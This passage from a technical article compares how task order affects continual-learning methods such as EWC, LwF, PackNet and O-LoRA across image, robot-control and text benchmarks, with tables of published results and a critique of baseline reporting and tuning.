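| Small, EWC | 45.13 (0.86) | 40.18 (7.88) | 41.62 (3.54) | 4.95 |
| Small, LwF | 44.06 (−0.44) | 45.04 (1.89) | 42.36 (0.63) | 2.68 |
| Wide, fine-tuning | 25.28 (24.15) | 19.67 (29.95) | 25.25 (22.69) | 5.61 |
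| Wide, EWC | 31.10 (17.07) | 28.35 (21.16) | 29.91 (15.77) | 2.75 |
| Wide, LwF | 46.79 (1.19) | 42.66 (1.07) | 43.87 (1.26) | 4.13 |
| Deep, fine-tuning | 20.82 (20.60) | 23.90 (17.91) | 15.33 (20.66) | 8.57 |
| Deep, EWC | 29.14 (7.92) | 24.45 (15.22) | 22.32 (13.86) | 6.82 |
| Deep, LwF | 32.28 (2.58) | 27.61 (3.70) | 30.77 (2.51) | 4.67 |

EWC and LwF both beat fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of network and order, though EWC led by only 0.6 points on the deep network in the easy-to-hard order.

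EWC's accuracy depended more on the network than on the task order. In the random order, it fell from 45.1% on the small network to 31.1% on the wide one, while LwF's accuracy rose slightly. On the wide network, LwF led EWC by 14 to 16 points in every order. The order affected which method scored higher only on the small and base networks, where their scores were close.

LwF's spread across task orders was also larger on the wide and deep networks than on the base network, so its near-constant result on the base network is not a general property of the method. On the wide network, EWC had the smallest spread of the three methods but still forgot more than 15 points per task.

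A revision of the survey changed some scores for PackNet, a method that freezes a separate subset of weights for each task. On the base network in the random order, PackNet's accuracy rose from 47.67% to 49.13%. The fine-tuning scores stayed the same in all three orders, and EWC's score on the small network stayed at 45.13%.

### What "insignificant" covers

The top of the ranking supports De Lange and colleagues. On the base network, PackNet came first in all three orders, followed by iCaRL, which stores old images, and then memory aware synapses (MAS). MAS penalises weight changes much as EWC does but measures a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the network's outputs. The revised survey concludes more narrowly that task order had minimal influence on the general trends.

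The lower rankings changed with task order. Among twelve methods for reducing forgetting, including two simple forms of replay, EWC came sixth in the random order, ninth in the easy-to-hard order and fourth in the hard-to-easy order. Synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards, was even less steady. On the small network it scored 23.9% in the random order and 40.4% in the hard-to-easy order. The survey's summary lists SI as the method most affected by task order, which fits poorly with the conclusion that order is insignificant.

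The curriculum hypothesis failed as a general rule. PackNet and MAS scored 2 to 5 points higher from easy to hard than from hard to easy on all four networks. EWC and SI scored higher from hard to easy on three of the four. Averaging over methods partly cancels these effects, but anyone deploying a single method would get that method's effect. The results show only that task order does not affect all methods in the same direction, which is a weaker claim than that it has no effect.

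### Could chance explain the 8 points?

The survey gives one score for each method, network and order, without error bars, so it has no direct estimate of chance variation.

The choice of test images can explain only small differences in accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 10,000 test images, 50 per class, so an average accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The effect of randomness in training is less certain.

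The survey seems to contain an accidental repeat that gives a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Two tables report results for GEM, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's replay method, on the base network with five passes through each task's data. The score is 45.1% in one table and 42.1% in the other. With twice as many stored images, the scores are 41.8% and 43.9%. If these are repeat runs, a single score has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the 8.3-point gap between two EWC runs, but it could account for LwF's spread of 1.9 points.

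This estimate is uncertain because it rests on two pairs of scores from a different method, which picks its stored images at random, and because the two tables may differ in some unstated setting. EWC's scores also vary more across task orders on the base network than on the other three, so using the base network alone overstates the typical effect.

Agreement between networks is somewhat better evidence. EWC was less accurate in the easy-to-hard order than in the random order on all four networks, by 5.0, 8.3, 2.8 and 4.7 points, and it forgot more on all four. If order made no difference and the runs were independent, all four accuracy gaps would have the same sign one time in eight. That is well short of the usual standard for significance, but a real effect of a few points is more likely than not. Both orders begin with the same task, so the first task cannot be the cause, unlike in the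 traffic-forecasting experiments, where the choice of first task accounted for nearly all of the order effect.

*Continual Learning with Neuron Activation Importance* (2021) tested two relatives of EWC, MAS and SI, on a much larger sample of task orders. It also split Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes, but shuffled the tasks into 50 random orders and reported a "degree of interference" for each position in the sequence. Average interference ranged from 2.5 to 9.3 points for MAS, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 2.8, and from 2.2 to 7.4 points for SI, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 2.3. Random reordering thus typically changed the interference at a given position by a couple of points. These figures cannot be compared directly with EWC's 8 points, because they don't measure average accuracy and the standard deviations include chance differences between runs.

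### Animals, plants and fungi

Random groups of classes are only a weak test of the effect of task order. De Lange and colleagues also used iNaturalist, a dataset of nature photographs, with ten broad groups of species as the tasks. These ranged in size from fungi, with 5 classes and 645 training images, to birds, with 314 classes and almost 66,000 training images. The network was an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet.

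The survey's "random" order was alphabetical by Latin name, from amphibians to reptiles. The other two orders began with birds. One always continued with the remaining group most related to those already learned, and the other with the least related.

| Order | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 45.59 | 17.02 |
| Related groups next | 44.12 | 16.27 |
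| Unrelated groups next | 48.27 | 11.46 |

Joint training reached 63.90%. Fine-tuning forgot least when neighbouring tasks were dissimilar, as most of the theory predicts. But the orders also place the large tasks at different points. The related order ended with insects and plants, two of the three largest groups, while the unrelated order ended with mammals, a mixed group of other animals, and amphibians. Large tasks involve more weight updates, so ending on them could cause more forgetting regardless of how similar they are to the other tasks.

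LwF did badly on iNaturalist. In the alphabetical order, its forgetting was 13.77 points, compared with about 3 points with the base network in Tiny ImageNet's random order. It prevented 19% of fine-tuning's forgetting, compared with 89% on Tiny ImageNet. Its average accuracy was 45.39%, slightly below fine-tuning's. LwF's best score in any of the three orders was 48.02%, so it was also slightly below fine-tuning in the unrelated order. The Tiny ImageNet finding that both methods beat fine-tuning in every order therefore does not extend to iNaturalist.

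De Lange and colleagues attribute LwF's forgetting to the large differences between the groups of species, which fits the method's dependence on the new task's inputs. Dropout is another likely cause. The AlexNet runs on iNaturalist used it, while the main Tiny ImageNet runs did not. When they added dropout to the small Tiny ImageNet network, LwF's forgetting rose from −0.4 to 18.4 points and its accuracy fell from 44.1% to 31.6%. Oren and Wolf later found the same weakness. The iNaturalist runs changed both the tasks and the use of dropout, so they don't show how much each contributed.

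Encoder-based lifelong learning extends LwF by penalizing changes to the network's internal features. This penalty raised accuracy by 7.9 points in the alphabetical order and 1.1 points in the related order, but made little difference in the unrelated order. These results are another sign that order matters when tasks are unequal. A test in only one order could have shown a large improvement or little to none.

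### One small task can do the damage

EWC reached 54.0% in its best iNaturalist order, 6 points above LwF's best, but its accuracy on earlier tasks dipped in all three orders when it was trained on the tiny fungi task. In the alphabetical order, fungi came fifth, and EWC's accuracy dipped on all four earlier tasks. SI and MAS also dipped. In the unrelated order, fungi came second, and accuracy on birds dipped with both EWC and fine-tuning. In the related order, fungi came sixth, and EWC dipped again. De Lange and colleagues conclude that EWC seems the most susceptible to tasks of very different sizes, especially small ones. They plot these dips but don't list their size.

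The network trained little on fungi. With 200 images per batch, each pass takes four weight updates, so the maximum of 70 passes comes to 280 updates, fewer than the roughly 330 in a single pass through the bird images. De Lange and colleagues suggest that training on a few images from a few classes makes the network fit that one task too closely. The learning rate may have contributed, because they chose it separately for each task, based on what worked best on the new data.

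EWC's accuracy partly recovered after the dip, so the result depends on when EWC is tested. A sequence ending with fungi would test it when its accuracy was lowest, but none of the three orders ended that way.

In another experiment in the survey, De Lange and colleagues split Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes each and added a final task unlike the others, recognising house numbers in street photographs. The averages in the last column include this final task.

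| Method | Average after 40 tasks | House numbers | Average after all 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.2 | 93.7 | 22.4 |
| LwF | 64.0 | 88.5 | 61.2 |
| MAS | 60.4 | 88.4 | 35.9 |
| PackNet | 67.5 | 26.6 | 66.5 |

MAS looked almost as good as LwF for 40 tasks, then lost 24.5 points on one. The tuning procedure had halved MAS's penalty strength so that it could learn the house numbers. PackNet kept its performance on the old tasks but had no free weights left to learn the new one properly.

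LwF's small loss is surprising because house numbers are poor inputs for preserving answers about photographs of animals and objects. Its other results on dissimilar tasks, such as adding handwritten digits to an ImageNet network, had been much worse. The experiment did not include EWC. EWC might collapse as MAS did, since the methods are similar, but they estimate importance differently enough that this remains uncertain.

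### When the model has to work without the task's identity

All these networks received the identity of the task at test time. A system that accepts photographs from the public would often lack this information. Van de Ven and Tolias tested the same methods on the same split digits in all three settings to measure how much this matters, with 20 random seeds each. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

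| Test setting | Fine-tuning | EWC | LwF | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental: task given | 87.2 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental: task not given, same two answers throughout | 59.2 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 98.4 |
| Class-incremental: choice among all ten digits | 19.9 | 20.0 | 23.9 | 97.9 |

When the task was given, EWC closed 92% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and LwF closed 99%. In the domain-incremental setting, EWC closed 12% and LwF 31%. In the class-incremental setting, EWC closed almost none of it and LwF 5%.

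In the domain-incremental setting, all five pairs share the same two outputs, so training on each new pair can overwrite the rule the network used for the earlier ones. EWC's gain of 4.7 points over fine-tuning is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

EWC can do well in this setting. On ten tasks of scrambled digits, where the network had to name the digit without knowing the scrambling pattern, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.3% accuracy for EWC, 78.5% for fine-tuning and 72.6% for LwF. EWC benefits here because each label means the same thing in every task. LwF also scored below fine-tuning when the task was given.

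More basically, the class-incremental setting is harder because neither EWC's penalty nor its loss on new digits measures whether the network can tell a 1 from an 8. The penalty's Fisher values for the first pair show only which weights help to tell 0 from 1. Replay lets the network learn such distinctions by training on old and new digits together. When van de Ven and Tolias trained a second network to generate imitation digits from earlier tasks and combined them with distillation, accuracy reached 91.8%. iCaRL, with 2,000 stored images, reached 94.6%.

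Later work has not contradicted this pattern. Masana and colleagues saw EWC collapse in the same way on photographs, and van de Ven still supplied the task's identity in a 2025 comparison of Fisher calculations.

The test setting also affects how much results vary by chance, which matters when comparing task orders. In the domain-incremental digit runs, fine-tuning's standard error of 2.0 points over 20 seeds implies a standard deviation of about 9 points between single runs. EWC's was similar, so two single runs could easily differ by 8 points even if order had no effect. When the task was given, EWC's standard deviation was only about 1 point.

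In the class-incremental runs, EWC's accuracy averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Reordering the five pairs of digits would probably not change that average, so EWC would appear almost perfectly robust to task order, even though the network would still recognise little beyond the last two digits it was trained on.

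## Robot control in three task orders

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks in three orders. With EWC, the final success rate was 66% in one order but 46% and 48% in the other two. Forgetting never exceeded 5 percentage points, so the gap came almost entirely from differences in how well the network learned each new task.

### The tasks and the test

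The ten tasks come from Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated arm. Wołczyk and colleagues picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. Their standard order is hammer, push-wall, faucet-close, push-back, stick-pull, handle-press-side, push, shelf-place, window-close and peg-unplug-side. To choose this order, they measured how much training on each task helps with each of the others, then arranged the tasks so that the amount of help varies widely along the sequence.

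The network learns by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting to the reward they bring. Its input is 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and its output is four numbers that move the arm and the gripper. It practises each task for a million steps. An attempt succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its goal. Final success, the counterpart of average accuracy, is the mean success rate over all ten tasks after training on the last one.

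The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Wołczyk and colleagues applied EWC only to the actor, because the critic is not needed to control the arm after training. Penalising changes to the critic as well made the results much worse. They used the single running penalty that Huszár recommends. Each task had its own output layer, so the network always had information about which task it was performing.

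The test compared fine-tuning, EWC and PackNet in the standard task order and in two random permutations of it, with the same settings throughout. The benchmark did not include LwF. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals from at least 20 runs each.

| Measure and method | Standard order | Permutation 1 | Permutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success, fine-tuning | 0.10 [0.10, 0.11] | 0.10 [0.10, 0.10] | 0.10 [0.10, 0.10] |
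| Final success, EWC | 0.66 [0.63, 0.69] | 0.46 [0.43, 0.50] | 0.48 [0.43, 0.52] |
| Final success, PackNet | 0.87 [0.85, 0.89] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.84] | 0.84 [0.81, 0.86] |
| Forgetting, fine-tuning | 0.74 [0.72, 0.75] | 0.72 [0.69, 0.74] | 0.73 [0.72, 0.75] |
| Forgetting, EWC | 0.03 [0.01, 0.06] | 0.02 [0.00, 0.04] | 0.05 [0.03, 0.07] |
| Forgetting, PackNet | 0.01 [−0.01, 0.02] | 0.03 [0.01, 0.05] | 0.01 [0.00, 0.03] |
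| Forward transfer, fine-tuning | 0.32 [0.29, 0.35] | 0.18 [0.13, 0.23] | 0.22 [0.19, 0.26] |
| Forward transfer, EWC | 0.02 [−0.05, 0.07] | −0.45 [−0.50, −0.41] | −0.54 [−0.68, −0.42] |
| Forward transfer, PackNet | 0.38 [0.36, 0.41] | 0.25 [0.19, 0.30] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] |

Fine-tuning scored 0.10 in every order because the network could do little besides the last of its ten tasks. Its order spread was zero because it did equally badly in every order. EWC's order spread was 0.20 and PackNet's was 0.05. EWC's drop in the two permuted orders is unlikely to be due to chance, since its intervals there lie far below its interval for the standard order.

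### Good retention, poor learning

Forward transfer here compares two learning curves. If S is the average success rate during training on a task, and S₀ is the same average for a network that learns only that task, then

forward transfer = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

EWC's mean forward transfer in the first permutation is −0.45. For example, a network would have this forward transfer if it averaged 0.42 after earlier tasks and a fresh network averaged 0.60 over its million steps, because (0.42 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = −0.45.

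Some tasks influence mean forward transfer much more than others. One replay method in the benchmark seems to have failed completely on both push and shelf-place, yet its forward transfer was −2.92 on push and −0.24 on shelf-place. A fresh network learns push quickly, so failing on it lowers the score more. A mean of −0.54 could therefore come largely from a few easy tasks.

Success rates do not have this problem. Wołczyk and colleagues average forgetting over all ten tasks, so adding it to final success gives the mean success rate just after the network trained on each task:

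| Order | Fine-tuning | EWC | PackNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Permutation 1 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Permutation 2 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

EWC's success just after training was 0.21 lower in the first permutation than in the standard order, while forgetting fell by 0.01. In the second permutation, final success was 0.18 lower than in the standard order, and poorer learning accounts for 0.16 of that drop. EWC's forgetting scores were similar across the three orders (0.03, 0.02 and 0.05), so they don't show how much worse it performed in the two permutations.

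Fine-tuning learned the tasks almost equally well in every order, so the permutations were not much harder in themselves. It learned more slowly in the permutations, where its forward transfer was 0.10 to 0.14 lower. EWC's forward transfer fell by 0.47 and 0.56, so most of its drop came from the EWC penalty.

EWC's penalty stiffens with every task and leaves less room for later ones. In a longer experiment, the network went through the ten tasks twice, with new output layers the second time. EWC's mean forward transfer fell from 0.02 on the first pass to −0.39 on the second. Fine-tuning's also fell, from 0.32 to 0.08, so the penalty is not the only cause. A growing penalty also can't explain the differences between orders by itself, because it grows over ten tasks in every order. The orders differ in which tasks set the penalties and which have to be learned under them.

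A network's resistance to change may do more harm in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because the network collects its own training data. An image classifier trains on the same images however badly it performs. A robot arm that keeps repeating old movements may rarely reach the new goal, leaving it few successes to learn from. Wołczyk and colleagues mentioned hindered exploration as a possible cause of poor transfer but did not test it for EWC.

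EWC can reduce forward transfer as early as the third task. Wołczyk and colleagues built eight three-task sequences in which the first task helps with the third more than the second does. Mean forward transfer to the third task was 0.57 when training went straight there from the first. With the second task in between, it was 0.40 for fine-tuning and 0.08 for EWC. EWC beat fine-tuning in only two of the eight sequences, although a method that preserves the first task should be good at carrying its benefits past the second. In the sequence window-close, handle-press-side, peg-unplug-side, forward transfer was 0.80 without the second task, 0.79 with fine-tuning and 0.06 with EWC.

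### Was the penalty tuned to the standard order?

Wołczyk and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.01 to 100,000, in tenfold steps, and chose 10,000 because it gave the best final success. They do not say which task order they used for this search. They had tuned the shared training settings on the standard sequence, repeated twice, so they probably tuned the penalty there too.

If the permutation runs used a penalty strength tuned for a different order, the drop from 0.66 to 0.46 combines the effect of order on EWC at its best with the loss from a poorly suited setting. The runs look overprotected because the network forgot very little and learned badly, so a weaker penalty might have scored higher. The best strength can change with the setup. When Wołczyk and colleagues replaced the separate output layers with a single shared one, the best strength in their search was 1,000 instead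 of 10,000.

Repeating the search in each order would separate the two effects. If EWC then reached 0.66 in every order, the tuning would explain its lower scores. But retuning wouldn't help someone who has to set the penalty strength before knowing which tasks will come and in what order.

### Twenty more orders

Wołczyk and colleagues also averaged results over 20 random orders of the same ten tasks.

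| Method | Standard order | Mean of 20 random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 [0.07, 0.09] |
| Uniform penalty | 0.48 | 0.42 [0.34, 0.49] |
| EWC | 0.66 | 0.53 [0.48, 0.58] |
| PackNet | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.72 [0.68, 0.76] |

(The paper reports two different scores for PackNet in the standard order.)

The standard order inflates EWC's score by about 13 points and PackNet's by 11 to 15. The three-order test did not reveal the inflation for PackNet because the test's two random permutations both happened to give PackNet scores well above its 20-order average.

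The confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how much order matters for each method. If each of the 20 orders had one run, EWC's interval implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between runs in different orders. Its intervals in the three fixed orders imply about 10 points between runs in the same order. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points for order itself. The same calculation gives about 9 points for PackNet. The published intervals are rounded, so these estimates could easily be off by a few points, but they do not support the impression that EWC is far more sensitive to order than PackNet.

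The ranking is better supported, because PackNet came first and EWC second both in the standard order and on average over the 20 random orders. In a separate test with 30 tasks in random orders, PackNet scored 0.70, EWC 0.44 and fine-tuning 0.04.

### Later robot experiments

Later studies have not settled the question, partly because some keep the standard order. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses that order with newer versions of the tasks, because the originals had faults such as observations that left out relevant information. Other studies vary the order only for selected methods. *Adaptive Memory Crystallization for Autonomous AI Agent Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) compares EWC with other methods on all 50 Meta-World tasks but tests five extra orders only for its own method and one replay method. *Dream to Remember* (2026)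 tests its own method in four orders of eight tasks from CALVIN, another robot benchmark. Final success ranged from 74.6% to 78.9%, and the default order ranked third.

*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026) ran EWC on the same ten tasks in two orders, and EWC failed in the opposite way. The study trained a much larger network to imitate 2,500 expert demonstrations per task instead of learning from reward.

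| Method | Standard order: success (forgetting), % | Shuffled order: success (forgetting), % |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.9 (73.0) | 26.1 (68.3) |
| EWC | 17.6 (73.7) | 17.0 (70.6) |
| Generated replay | 85.3 (8.2) | 85.8 (6.1) |

On the robot control tasks, EWC learned new tasks well but later forgot them. Its scores differed by only 0.6 points between two task orders because it did badly in both. The results for the shuffled order have no error bars, so EWC's 9-point deficit relative to fine-tuning in that order may be partly due to chance.

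The penalty was probably too weak. Wang and colleagues replaced the per-weight Fisher values with an approximation that protects a single direction of change for each old task, which leaves the network's 83 million weights almost entirely free to move. They also report a search over penalty strengths only for EWC combined with replay, where replay already does much to preserve old tasks. The two studies differ in so many ways that they cannot show whether imitation, network size or the form of the penalty caused the reversal.

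Low forgetting combined with poor new learning reappeared in large pretrained robot models. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with LoRA to fine-tune a model that takes in images and written instructions and outputs arm movements. They tested it on three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for lifelong robot learning.

| Task group | Fine-tuning: success (forgetting), % | EWC: success (forgetting), % |
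|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 (0.3) | 66.1 (0.7) |
| Object | 93.2 (1.0) | 82.6 (0.1) |
| Long-horizon | 89.8 (−2.4) | 86.6 (0.8) |

Fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting, so EWC had little to prevent and only slowed learning. On the spatial tasks, fine-tuning raised success by 24.3 points and EWC by 9.3. But EWC with a penalty strength of zero is the same as fine-tuning, so a wide enough search over penalty strengths should not leave EWC 15 points behind. Hu and colleagues searched only within a factor of ten of published values, which was evidently too narrow.

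Only fine-tuning was tested on three further orders of the spatial tasks. It scored between 79.8% and 81.2% in all four orders, including the original. This stability depends on the training set-up. Forgetting on the spatial tasks rose to 78.7 points when imitation learning replaced reinforcement learning, and to 40.9 points when all the weights were trained instead of only LoRA adapters.

A network whose weights resist change can also have an advantage when conditions change gradually. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) gradually raised and lowered the body mass of a simulated walking figure during training. EWC earned more reward than methods that reset part of the network to keep it adaptable. The old solution stays nearly right when conditions change slowly, whereas an arm that moves from hammering to closing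 a faucet needs a new one.

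## Text classification and grammar correction in several task orders

In tests on text tasks with T5-large, a pretrained language model, the task order determined whether EWC or LwF scored higher. Both beat sequential fine-tuning in all six orders, by 8 to 43 points. But a form of low-rank adaptation with no penalty and no replay beat both in every order, by at least 11 points.

### Low-rank adapters

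Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small learned correction to a model's frozen weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, then with LoRA its output is

h = Wx + ABx

Training changes only A and B. The matrix W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. With d = k = 1,000 and r = 8, W has a million weights, while A and B together have 16,000.

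With r = 1, B is a single row and A a single column. Multiplying B by the input gives one number, which measures how well the input matches a learned pattern. The layer then shifts its output in the direction A by that amount. It also shifts its output for inputs from an old task that match the new pattern, so a model can forget even though its original weights never change.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed a method called O-LoRA to limit this damage. It gives each task a new adapter (a new pair A and B), freezes the earlier adapters, and adds a penalty to the loss:

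λ₁ × (sum of the squared entries of AᵢᵀAₜ, over all earlier tasks i)

The penalty is zero when the columns of the new Aₜ are orthogonal to those of every earlier Aᵢ. The new adapter then moves the layer's output only in directions that the old adapters did not use. It can still change the output for old inputs, so protecting earlier tasks depends on the rest of the network being insensitive to those directions.

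### T5-large in six orders

To test O-LoRA, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared it with EWC, LwF and other methods on four text classification tasks. DBpedia contains Wikipedia entries to sort by topic, Yahoo contains questions to sort by topic, AG News contains news stories, and Amazon contains product reviews to sort by sentiment. They used three of the 24 possible orders:

- Order 1: DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo, AG News
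- Order 2: DBpedia, Amazon, AG News, Yahoo
- Order 3: Yahoo, Amazon, AG News, DBpedia

Orders 4 to 6 contain 15 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. They include the same four tasks, three more collections of reviews, and tests of logical inference, reading comprehension and word meaning. Orders 4 and 5 end with Yahoo, and order 6 ends with a word-meaning task.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

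| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Spread, 1–3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 | Spread, 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 18.9 | 24.9 | 41.7 | 22.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| EWC | 48.7 | 47.7 | 54.5 | 6.8 | 45.3 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 1.1 |
| LwF | 54.4 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 47.4 | 7.0 |
| Replay | 55.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 6.1 | 55.0 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 1.9 |
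| One adapter for all tasks | 44.6 | 32.7 | 53.7 | 21.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| New adapter per task, no penalty | 66.0 | 64.9 | 68.3 | 3.4 | 63.3 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 4.8 |
| O-LoRA | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | – | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | – |

Learning without forgetting (LwF) led elastic weight consolidation (EWC) by more than 5 points in orders 1 and 2, and EWC led by 4.9 points in order 3. LwF was the only method whose lowest score on the shorter sequences came in order 3. On the longer sequences, LwF led in orders 4 and 6, and EWC led by 1.4 points in order 5.

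The gains over fine-tuning also depended heavily on the order:

| Gain over fine-tuning | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 29.8 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 38.1 |
| LwF | 35.5 | 28.2 | 7.9 | 42.7 | 35.7 | 39.9 |

Both gains were smallest in order 3, where fine-tuning did best. This is partly because a high fine-tuning score leaves less room for improvement. But LwF also closed a smaller share of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training in order 3 (21%) than in order 1 (58%).

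On the short sequences, EWC's scores varied by 6.8 points across task orders and LwF's by 4.8, compared with 22.8 for fine-tuning. However, both methods ended an average of 28 to 30 points below joint training. Replay beat both in all six orders, by 0.8 to 10.1 points over the better of the two.

Adding a new adapter for each task, with no penalty or replay, averaged 66.4% over the short orders, compared with 50.3% for EWC and 52.3% for LwF. It beat the better of the two by 11.6 to 14.3 points in every order. EWC and LwF look useful next to full fine-tuning, but on this evidence plain adapters are a better choice than either.

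### A floor that is too low

Some of the fine-tuning scores are too low for forgetting to be the only cause. In order 1, the scores on the four tasks average 18.9%, so they add up to 75.6. AG News came last in that order, so the model scored at most 75.6% on the task it had just learned. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a much smaller model, on AG News alone and reached 94.6%.

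The scores for one adapter trained on all tasks are even stranger. In order 5, the average of 0.6% over 15 tasks means the scores add up to about 9%, so the model scored no more than that on the last task, Yahoo, where guessing among ten topics would have scored 10%. In order 6, the scores add up to about 29%, and the last task was a yes-or-no question about word meaning, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because a model that had forgotten its earlier tasks would still beat chance on the latest one. More likely, training became unstable or the model stopped producing valid labels, since T5 writes its answers as text and any other wording counts as wrong.

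If fine-tuning also failed in this way, some of the gain from EWC and LwF may come from steadier training instead of better retention. Wang, Chen and colleagues report only the final averages, not the accuracy on each task just after learning it, which would settle the question.

The last task also helps explain why fine-tuning did so well in order 3. In Sun and colleagues' single-task runs, GPT-2 scored 99.1% on DBpedia and 73.9% on Yahoo. A model that retained only its last task would therefore average about 25% in order 3, which ends with DBpedia, and 18% in order 2, which ends with Yahoo. This difference accounts for 6 of the 17 points between the two orders. The other 11 must come mostly from the earlier tasks, which the model retained better in order 3.

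It is also hard to say how much of the variation is chance. According to the caption of the main table, every score is an average of three runs, but the text refers to "three independent runs with different task orders", which could mean one run per order. There are no error bars. Two other tables give a rough idea of the noise, because both report O-LoRA on T5-base, a smaller model, in the same orders. In order 2, one table has 75.8%, while the other has between 71.1% and 73.4% at four different ranks. Small changes in the settings or chance can evidently cause differences of 2 to 4 points. EWC's 1.4-point lead in order 5 is smaller than that, but its 4.9-point lead in order 3 is probably real.

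### What did the EWC and LwF baselines actually run?

Wang, Chen and colleagues write that all their baselines use LoRA except the methods based on prompts. A few lines later they describe EWC as fine-tuning the whole model with a penalty, and they describe replay and sequential fine-tuning as training the whole model as well. Both statements cannot be right, and the size of EWC's effect depends on which one is:

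| If EWC trained… | The matching baseline without a penalty averages | EWC's average gain on orders 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| all the weights | 28.5 | +21.8 |
| one adapter for all tasks | 43.7 | +6.6 |
| a new adapter per task | 66.4 | −16.1 |

In the second case, EWC would have gained 15.0 points in order 2 but only 0.8 in order 3, and LwF would have fallen 4.1 points below its baseline in order 3. The usual conclusion, that both methods beat training with no protection against forgetting in every order, holds only if all the weights were trained.

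Wang, Chen and colleagues also describe LwF in an unusual way. They say it keeps the shared representation layer close to its earlier state, whereas Li and Hoiem's original loss matches the old output probabilities. Penalising changes to internal features is a different method, and task order could affect it differently.

The O-LoRA paper gives no penalty strength for EWC or LwF, but it lists O-LoRA's settings in detail. The weight λ₁ was 0.5 throughout the short orders but varied by task in the long ones. In order 4 it was 0.5 for the first eleven tasks and 5 for the last four, and in order 6 it fell to 0.02 for the third task. A second weight, λ₂, also varied, though it does not appear in the paper's formula for the loss. The paper does not explain how these values were chosen. Someone who meets the tasks one at a time could not easily repeat such tuning. If EWC and LwF had a single fixed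 strength, the comparison favours O-LoRA. Even with its own settings for each order, O-LoRA dropped to 64.8% in order 5, about 7 points below its other long-order scores.

The test also helps the model by including an instruction and the list of allowed labels in every prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues stress that the model is not told which task each input belongs to, but a model given a list of news topics is unlikely to answer with a sentiment. This makes the test closer to task-incremental learning than to choosing among the labels of all the tasks, the setting where EWC and LwF do worst on images.

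The headline result also differs between the text and the table. In the text, O-LoRA improves on LFPT5, the previous best method, by more than 24%, but in the table their averages are 75.8 and 72.7, a difference of 3.1 points.

### The same numbers in later papers

*Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reuses these scores without rerunning the methods. Its scores for fine-tuning, EWC and LwF match the O-LoRA paper's to the last decimal in all six orders. The paper introduces N-LoRA, which pushes most adapter weights towards zero so that the adapters of different tasks seldom change the same weights.

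An error in another row suggests copying. The O-LoRA paper gives 2.3, 0.6 and 1.9 for one adapter on the long orders, with an average of 1.6. Yang and colleagues give 0.6, 1.9 and 1.6, with the same average. The first number is missing, the others have moved one column to the left, and the average appears twice. Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, have the same rows with the same error. But they describe LwF as matching the previous model's outputs on the new data, so the same six numbers are now reported for two different methods.

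Copying baseline results is common and saves computing time, but it makes this comparison uneven. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained for one pass through each task's data, Cao and Wu trained their method for two, and Yang and colleagues trained N-LoRA for ten. N-LoRA's lead over O-LoRA on the short orders, 78.8% to 75.8%, could come partly from the extra training.

Both later teams also tuned their own methods to the task order. Yang and colleagues used a sparsity weight of 0.55 in order 5 and 1.8 in order 6, with different learning rates. Cao and Wu concede that tuning their method may depend on the task order. The three papers report the same EWC and LwF scores, so for those two methods they provide the results of only one experiment, and its settings are unknown.

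### Three tasks in every order

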